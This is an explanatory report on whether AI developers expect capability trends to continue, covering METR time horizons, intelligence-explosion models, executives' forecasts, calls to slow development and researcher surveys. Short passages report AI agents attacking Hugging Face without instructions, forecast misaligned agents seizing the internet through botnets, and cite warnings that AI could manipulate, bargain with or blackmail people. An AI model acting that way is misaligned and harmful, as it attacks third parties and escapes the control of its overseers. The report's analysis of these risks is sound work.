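# Do AI developers expect capability trends to continue, and on what evidence?

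## What it means for a capability trend to continue

A capability trend is the path over time of some measure of what the best AI models can do: a benchmark score, say, or the length of the programming jobs they can finish alone. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the top of such measures, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most people who build these models expect progress to go on, and some expect it to speed up. But "progress will go on" can mean at least four things, and speakers often slide from one to another:

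- Inputs will keep growing. Developers will buy more computing power, gather more data and find more efficient training methods.
- Measured capability will keep rising at its recent rate.
- Measured capability will rise faster than it has been rising.
- Artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive work), will arrive by a given date.

One can believe that inputs will keep growing and doubt that capabilities will improve much. An investor may be certain that companies will finish their data centres and still suspect that the models trained in them will be only slightly better than today's. Capability can also rise while an input falls. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, says that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5. GPT-5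 nevertheless does better on a range of benchmarks.

People who say a capability trend will continue may mean that capabilities will rise at the same rate or that they will rise faster, and these predictions conflict. The argument for a faster rise relies on AI doing more of the research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models almost twice as fast in October 2026 as in earlier years, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

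Forecast dates for AGI are also hard to compare because people define AGI differently. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use the term mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They cite a survey whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, even though the two targets sound alike. Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

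### How developers make a model

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage can grow or stall on its own. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers track this stage with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This works most easily in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. Finally, a model can use extra computing power when someone asks it a question, by writing out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before it answers.

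Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from training done after pretraining and from computing power used when the model runs. Capability may therefore keep rising while the methods behind the gains change, so a forecaster has to ask how much more improvement the newer methods can produce.

The inputs to AI training have grown quickly. Computing power for the largest training runs has risen about fivefold a year, training datasets about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency (how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing) twofold to sixfold. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if the fivefold growth continues until 2030, the largest models could have roughly 3,000 times the training compute of today's. They also cite forecasts that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips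 or data. At fivefold growth a year, a 125-fold increase takes three years and a 3,000-fold increase takes about five. The two figures differ by a factor of more than twenty, even though inputs are the easiest part of a capability trend to forecast.

### The time horizon and the ECI

METR introduced the best-known yardstick in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time that people typically need for tasks which the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new results, explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs each model six times on each task. Then it fits a logistic curve for the probability of success, p, against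 the logarithm of the human time, t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b log t)))

METR fits a and b separately for each model. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which a = b log t. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is shorter by a factor of e^(1.39/b), so the two horizons rise in proportion as long as b stays the same.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take people. The model usually finishes them several times faster, and it may still fail at some two-hour tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the problem. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knew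 the project would be quicker.

The estimated doubling time for the best models' time horizon depends heavily on the start date. METR's 2025 paper found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. With more data, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) supported the faster rate, putting the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Dror Poleg, whose online dashboard uses METR's results file, gives about 188 days for the whole series and about 129 days since 2023.

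What it means for a trend to continue also depends on the shape of the curve. METR fits an exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. An S-curve, which climbs and then levels off, is harder to rule out. METR does not fit one because it sees no sign of slowing, but it acknowledges that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. Small differences in the early data would also lead to very different estimates of where the curve levels off. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence about when growth will stop.

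By spring 2026, models had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This is because finding the task length at which a model fails half the time requires enough tasks that the model fails.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented new evaluations of public models in November. The new suite has more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but this trend is in tasks that software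 can mark. Work that calls for judgment lagged behind coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The other common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that a five-point rise in ECI corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, close to the 129-day doubling time in METR's data since 2023. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule was derived from the same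 models that METR had tested.

Naam himself distrusts conversions of ECI scores into time horizons. Using figures from inside the companies, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate includes an upward adjustment he made to the company's figure. The horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured, because a specialist may finish a task in a tenth of the time a generally skilled programmer needs, but a tenfold difference is too small to explain the whole gap.

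The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises a more basic problem. It argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, which we would need to know to measure how fast capability rises. For example, a steady gain of 14 points a year on the ECI is a straight line, but the same progress accelerates when converted to task length in hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a similar problem within METR's time-horizon scale. It refit the results of 26 models on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models that improve at a steady pace would appear to speed up while their time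 horizons pass through that easier range.

### One more year of the same trend

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. If the trend continues and the horizon doubles every d months, it will be about 12 × 2^(T/d) hours T months after February 2026.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
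| 7 months | 39 hours | 129 hours |
| 4 months | 96 hours | 768 hours |
| 89 days | 206 hours | about 3,530 hours |

Measured in 40-hour working weeks, the three lines reach about one week, two and a half weeks and five weeks after one year. After two years, the slowest reaches a little over three weeks and the fastest more than a year and a half of full-time work. Three people could therefore all expect the trend to continue while their two-year forecasts differ by a factor of up to 27. Every figure in the table is above 16 hours, so the tasks METR was using in the spring could not have reliably distinguished the three lines.

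Whether the trend continues depends on which rate counts as the trend. The online essay *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January figures, argues that the faster rate was probably temporary, because developers could scale up reinforcement learning quickly only while it used a small share of their computing power. The essay predicts a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. But two years at the faster rate would still leave models with horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied. The essay also notes that the ECI began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, which makes METR's choice of tasks a less likely explanation for the speed-up.

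The author then reasons that at least one of three things must be true: models can max out these benchmarks without being AGI, the fast pace ends soon, or AGI arrives in the late 2020s. Someone can consistently expect the curve to keep rising and still think AGI is far off, provided they accept that the benchmarks miss something important. METR's November results on judgment give that position some support. They also count against an outright stall, but are compatible with a longer doubling time.

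### The official range to 2030

The *International AI Safety Report*, the nearest thing to an official statement on the question, says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. Bengio and colleagues find little agreement among experts about which is most likely. They write that developers are "betting" that computing power will remain important, with hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-centre investments.

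The report includes four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030. If progress stalls, AI systems quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but people still have to prompt and check them closely. If it slows, they are useful assistants that still cannot robustly learn new skills. If it continues, they resemble expert collaborators and complete many digital tasks that would take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people in cognitive work. Progress could plateau because of diminishing returns from larger training runs or a fall in investment, among other reasons. It could accelerate mainly because AI contributes more and more to its own development. In a pilot study that the report cites, forecasters who specialise in AI gave a median probability of 20% that developers would soon make as much progress in two years as they made from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters, who are generalists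 with good track records, gave 8%.

The report by Bengio and colleagues uses "continue" in two senses. In the OECD scenario of that name, systems do month-long tasks in 2030. Elsewhere, the report extends METR's 80% horizon, then about 30 minutes, at one doubling every seven months, and arrives at tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The report's range still stands, but this literal projection of the old trend was too slow almost as soon as it came out. On the chart that Naam reproduces, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours at 80% success in early 2026.

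### Expectations, goals and conditional forecasts

A measured trend describes past progress, and the people who measured it do not necessarily expect it to continue. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says such progress could plausibly lead to AGI in the coming years, but also says that the report "should not be read as a forecast".

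An expectation is what a speaker thinks will happen, while a goal is what the speaker is trying to bring about. A company can announce a goal while privately thinking the odds are poor. Spending plans, such as the $65 billion and $500 billion that Bengio and colleagues cite for Meta and OpenAI, are goals about inputs. They become evidence of what the companies expect only as they commit the money. A company can also measure something without aiming for it. OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, puts its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours at 46% in October, up from 23% in March. It adds that this reporting does not signal an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human involvement.

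A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens, and many predictions about AI have a condition that the speaker leaves out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz states his in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Assuming nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were still nothing close to an AI that can fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If companies or governments do limit the pace, he expects it to take longer. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to make conditional forecasts as a rule, asking how their predicted dates would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. Conditions also matter when scoring forecasts. If a government halts training in 2027 and the predicted system does not appear, a forecast that assumed no slowdown has not been tested.

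## What company leaders and chief scientists have said

AI company leaders and chief scientists give different reasons for expecting progress. Some think present methods will keep working as developers add computing power. Others expect progress to speed up because AI now does part of the research. Several well-known AI developers think present methods can't reach human-level intelligence without new ideas. People also shift between these views. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, based his case mainly on computing power in June 2026 and mainly on AI-driven research by September.

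### Present methods and more computing power

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI able to transform the world could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. He based this on the current rate of improvement, though he acknowledges in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI may not advance as fast as he imagines. In June he pointed out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He now thought that "powerful AI", which he also calls "a country of geniuses in a data center", could exist within one to two years, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The first forecast points to about January 2028, which falls within the second's range of mid-2027 to mid-2028.

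His reason in June was scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model's loss falls as developers add computing power, data and model size. Outsiders can check part of this argument by repeating published scaling-law experiments on small models. But the laws only predict how well a model guesses text. Predicting a country of geniuses also requires a judgment about what a lower loss makes possible.

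Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) a night in mid-2023 when a research project called RLSlow produced its first results. The results convinced him that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. He and a colleague spent that night absorbing the idea that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetime. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the results at the time. The reasoning models sold since then are public evidence that the method worked, but they can't show how much further it will improve models.

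Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said on the company's podcast in December 2025 that there is a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an AI that can do the mental tasks most people can do. He first reached that date more than a decade ago by extending public trends in the growth of computing power and data. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI would probably be smarter than all of humanity combined by 2030 or 2031, but he offered little evidence beyond the speed of recent progress.

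### Acceleration from AI doing the research

By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The closest thing to outside confirmation is METR's October estimate that Anthropic's pace had almost doubled. The yearly rise in Epoch AI's index neither supports nor contradicts him, because it averages two years of data and a change that began in the summer would barely affect it.

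Pachocki also expects acceleration. He strongly expects the current pace to lead to recursive self-improvement, Kumari (2026) reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. He also warned of further jumps in capability "of equal or larger magnitude", according to Business Today's *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’*. Accounts differ on how soon he means. Mowshowitz (2026), paraphrasing him in *An Alien Mind*, takes him to mean a few years, on the basis of internal results. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* says only that it won't be long.

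OpenAI has published some of its internal evidence. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports the company's claim that its AI agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. Outsiders can't audit that ratio, which depends on how OpenAI converts an agent's output into working days. The ratio may also be a poor measure of research progress, since days of routine coding may advance research less than one good decision.

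Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given the most precise odds. In May 2026 he put the chance that an AI system builds its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. These figures imply that if no such system exists by 2027, there is about a 43% chance of one arriving by the end of 2028. The following month Clark and a colleague published Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *When AI builds itself* traces how the company's staff went from writing code themselves, to copying snippets from chatbots, to using agents that write and edit whole files. It draws this history from public benchmarks and from company records that only Anthropic can see.

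Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on the partisan news site Freedom Bunker. He gave no date.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) makes the most detailed public case for acceleration. Its 22 authors include Pachocki, Clark, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. It focuses on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

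They describe a feedback loop in which AI that gets better at research adds to the research workforce, and the larger workforce then builds better AI. To estimate that workforce's size, Chan and colleagues start from the roughly 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI can generate in a day. On an AI research benchmark, models wrote about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million researchers, and they allow for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that AI matches human experts and costs no more to run than today's systems. If a model needed to write a hundred times more text to do expert work, the workforce would be a hundred times smaller.

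More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, since ideas may get harder to find. Chan and colleagues model this with a formula that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. A higher λ means that extra labour adds more, and a higher β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if λ is greater than β, which means r = λ/β is greater than 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

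The estimates of r come from earlier work by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research and obtained central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months. Nine doublings then take

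4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months,

by which time progress would be more than ten times faster than today. A year of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks. The 17 months begin only when AI does all the research, and the authors say that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion.

The estimates are too uncertain to rule out a slowdown. Two of the three 90% intervals for r include values below 1, and one goes as low as 0.38. Ho and Whitfill's data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from more chips. On the other hand, the estimates could be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after pretraining. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their formula implies infinite progress in a finite time, which is impossible.

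A shortage of computing power could also stop the loop. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion can't happen if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it might happen if small experiments can show what will work in large models. Other possible bottlenecks are a shortage of training data, tasks that AI can't do, and training runs that take three months or more. To estimate r properly, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. Only the companies have those figures, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report them.

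The paper's best-known date, mid-2028, is also its most tentative. "Some tentative extrapolations" suggest that AI will by then automate AI research projects lasting months. These extend METR's time horizon at its faster rate of about one doubling every three months. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach about 7,700 hours by June 2028. That is nearly four years of full-time work, much more than a months-long project requires. With a doubling every five months, it would still reach about 580 hours, or roughly three and a half months of work. At the old seven-month rate, it would reach 192 hours, or less than five weeks.

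So the mid-2028 date could still hold if the trend slowed considerably. The weaker assumption is that a model with a long horizon on METR's tasks can do real research projects of the same length. METR's November results on judgment are evidence against this. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. But they also cite evidence that, in some situations, AI is now better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed.

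### Builders who think new ideas are needed

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist before he left to start his own company. He argues that large language models can't reach human-level intelligence, because learning to predict text does not teach a system how the physical world works or how to plan actions in it. He is working on "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in an environment.

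Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said AI agents could not retain what they learned on the job and were not good enough at using computers. He also criticised reinforcement learning as a crude way to teach, because when a model reaches the right answer, the training process rewards every step that led there, including the mistakes.

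Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told Patel a month later that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. Models do well on difficult tests but still make elementary mistakes, he said, because they generalise much worse than people do. He expected a system that learns as well as a person within five to 20 years. He later clarified that scaling present methods would keep producing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

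In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance that AI would have all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, but he thinks one or two more breakthroughs may be necessary.

One advantage the sceptics have over the company leaders is that their evidence is mostly public. Anyone who uses a model can see it repeat a mistake or forget a correction. But such evidence goes out of date quickly. Karpathy and Sutskever gave those interviews before any of the models of 2026 came out, and in September Pachocki wrote that reasoning models operate computers and carry out research projects. This weakens Karpathy's point about computer use more than Sutskever's about generalisation, since a model can master many tasks and still learn each one less efficiently than a person would.

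### Forecasts whose dates are still open

The table lists forecasts whose dates have not yet passed. Where a speaker gave a number of months or years, the date in brackets is that long after the month of the statement.

| Speaker and role | Date of statement | Event | Probability or date | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic chief executive, in Semafor | January 2026 | AI that transforms the world | Could be two years away (January 2028) | Improvement continues | Recent rate of improvement |
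| Amodei, in The Decoder | June 2026 | "A country of geniuses in a data center" | Possible in one to two years (mid-2027 to mid-2028) | Computing power keeps growing | Scaling laws |
| Amodei | September 2026 | Misaligned AI agents able to take over the internet with a botnet | Possible in 6–12 months (March to September 2027) | Agents become more capable but no better aligned | The Hugging Face attack; faster progress |
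| Amodei | September 2026 | AI cures most major diseases | Possible in 5–10 years (2031 to 2036) | Developers build AI carefully | Benefits he expects from AI in medicine |
| Clark, Anthropic co-founder | May 2026 | AI builds its successor without people | About 30% by 2027; about 60% by end of 2028 | None stated | AI's growing part in research |
| Pachocki, OpenAI chief scientist, in Kumari | September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | Strongly expected; no year | Current pace continues | Use of AI in OpenAI's research |
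| OpenAI, in The Straits Times | September 2026 | A "true automated AI researcher" | In less than two years (before September 2028) | A company goal | Progress of its own models |
| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | AI automates months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028, tentatively | METR's recent trend continues | Time horizons |
| Legg, Google DeepMind co-founder | December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 | None stated | Growth of computing power and data |
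| Hassabis, Google DeepMind chief executive | January 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 50% by end of decade | Perhaps one or two breakthroughs | Progress so far, with gaps remaining |
| Musk, head of xAI | January 2026 | AI smarter than all of humanity combined | Probably 2030 or 2031 | None stated | Speed of recent progress |
| Karpathy, OpenAI founding member | October 2025 | AGI | About a decade (2035) | Researchers solve continual learning, among other problems | Failures of present agents |
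| Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person | 5–20 years (2030 to 2045) | New research ideas | Poor generalisation |

The forecasts from people at Anthropic and OpenAI are mostly for 2027 and 2028, but they concern different events. An AI that can do months-long research projects might still need people to choose the projects, in which case the event Clark forecasts would not have happened. Amodei only forecasts what could happen, so he would not strictly have been wrong if 2028 passed without powerful AI. Clark, Legg and Hassabis give probabilities, which at least indicate how surprised they should be by the outcome.

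Forecasts are also hard to judge when the predicted event is vaguely defined. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived", according to The Straits Times. Legg's forecast has already come true by Huang's standard, but AGI may still be nine years away by Karpathy's.

### From "progress will continue" to "unless we slow it"

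Early in 2026 the company leaders usually forecast progress as if nothing would interfere with it. Amodei wrote in January that democracies must move carefully but fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies. In June he wanted mandatory testing and a government agency able to block dangerous models, but his forecast of one to two years did not depend on getting them. In September he wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

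His two reasons for this change were the acceleration since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had no instructions to attack it. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He did not revise his June forecast. Adding that year or two to it would give a date between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

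Other leaders soon agreed that the industry should slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace frontier development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly treats as support for the argument rather than for any policy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also lists Hassabis as a supporter. None of these replies included a new date.

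Pachocki also wrote that he expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns by developers to become common until the industry has shared safety standards. According to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*, he believes that no company has solved alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He predicts that AI will start to improve itself if development continues at its current pace, but he also expects developers to slow down. If this recursive self-improvement comes late, he might have been wrong about the technology or right about the slowdowns.

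Amodei turned his call into a legislative proposal on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. He proposes laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to *Anthropic* (2026), an article in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, the speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Regulators could extend the wait, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. The proposal only makes sense if AI is speeding up AI research. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei thinks today's models cannot build a successor without people but may be able to soon.

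Even the longer wait would have only a modest effect on the forecasts above. Delaying AI by a year would take four consecutive 90-day waits, even if all progress stopped during them, and people could keep working with older models. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which he called "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If time horizons double every four months and Anthropic's releases slip by the same six weeks, the horizon of its best model would be about a fifth shorter on any given date than it would otherwise have been. That difference is much smaller than the one between Clark's and Karpathy's forecasts.

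Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the plan puts too much trust in the regulator. He also argues that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect them from competition. His objections are about who should control the pace of AI, not about Amodei's forecast.

Altman also published an essay. According to The Free Press Journal, he and Amodei both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Altman had already called in September for US regulation and an agreement between the US and China.

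The US and Chinese governments and other developers may not support a slowdown. Alberto writes that President Trump rejected the September proposal and that China condemned it. At a forum in Hong Kong after the November essays, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the Chinese government on AI, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that might go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. The panellists reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement, so they seem to accept part of Amodei's assessment but reject the response he proposes. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. If these developers keep their pace, a slowdown at Anthropic and OpenAI may affect which company first reaches a given level of capability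 more than when that happens.

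## What surveys and interviews of AI researchers show

Company leaders make their forecasts in public, where investors and rivals hear them. Several groups have also asked researchers, who can answer anonymously, what they expect. The few frontier-company researchers who have given long interviews mostly think AI will take over more and more of AI research. The wider research community expects human-level AI sooner than it used to, though mostly later than company leaders do, and its estimates can shift by decades when the question is worded differently.

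### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven interviewees worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

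Seven participants had written papers that Field and colleagues found by searching for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement". Eight came from conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models and AI that writes code. The other ten came through recommendations and through contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. People found in these ways are more likely than most researchers to have thought about automated AI research and take it seriously.

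Early in the interviews, Field and colleagues asked, "How do you expect AI to accelerate AI R&D in the coming years?", which presupposes that it will. They also asked whether participants expected an intelligence explosion and how much automated AI research worried them compared with other AI risks. Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. This measures their concern, which can be high even for an event they think unlikely. In 18 interviews, participants worried that automated research would make every other danger from AI worse.

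Seventeen participants described much the same path: models become very good at coding, then take over parts of AI research, and finally run whole projects. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But the definitions made it easy to agree. Field and colleagues asked about any AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, whereas a stricter definition they cite requires AI that could replace any remote researcher at a leading company. They also described an intelligence explosion as exponential growth in which each generation of AI builds the next one faster. A participant could therefore have said yes while expecting either steady doublings, which are all that exponential growth requires, or the ever shorter doublings in the kind of explosion that Chan and colleagues model.

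The frontier-company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. One argued that a model that is really good at coding is already almost good enough for machine learning research. The same researcher said that once models can judge their own answers, progress no longer has to wait for people. A professor who shared this view sees much of AI research as an enormous search through possible settings for training and running a model. The professor said AI could do that search with enough computing power, and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

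University researchers were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. A PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change the field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. The student argued that a few research ideas are worth far more than all the others, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Across all groups, technical limits on explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, including computing power in 11 and data in five.

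The two camps' views overlap. Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to find the ideas harder. One frontier-company researcher thought data might limit how far AI could improve itself, and another expected gradual change that people could observe. The sceptical PhD student expected AI to find ways of making pretraining significantly more efficient within one or two years. Field and colleagues attribute the split between the camps partly to the different cultures and incentives of companies and universities.

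They also asked participants what evidence would change their minds. A researcher at a large technology company said an explosion would look more likely if models got better at judging research ideas in areas they had not been trained on. The evidence that Chan and colleagues cite conflicts with METR's November results on this point.

Some of the insiders' confidence comes from METR's public time-horizon chart. One frontier-company researcher assumes for planning purposes that the time horizon doubles about every four months, and guessed that a 40-hour horizon was five doublings away, which would have meant reaching it in spring 2027. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was already less than two doublings short of 40 hours. Forecasts like this one extrapolate METR's trend, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

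The counts from the interviews are approximate. Field identified the themes alone, and the authors used Anthropic's model Claude to sort participants into categories for their charts. They did not check whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way.

### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed far more people in less depth. It invites researchers who have published at leading AI venues and asks some of them when they expect "high-level machine intelligence". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asks others when machines will be able to do every occupation. The table gives the year by which each group saw a 50% chance of the milestone it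 was asked about.

| Survey | Whom AI Impacts invited | Responses | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 authors from two conferences | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | Authors from two conferences | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | About 20,000 authors from six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 19,874 addresses of authors from six venues | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 analysed | 2042 | 2098 |

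The 2024 figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts published the 2024 survey round in September 2026, and its notice, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, says respondents expect advanced AI "sooner than we thought".

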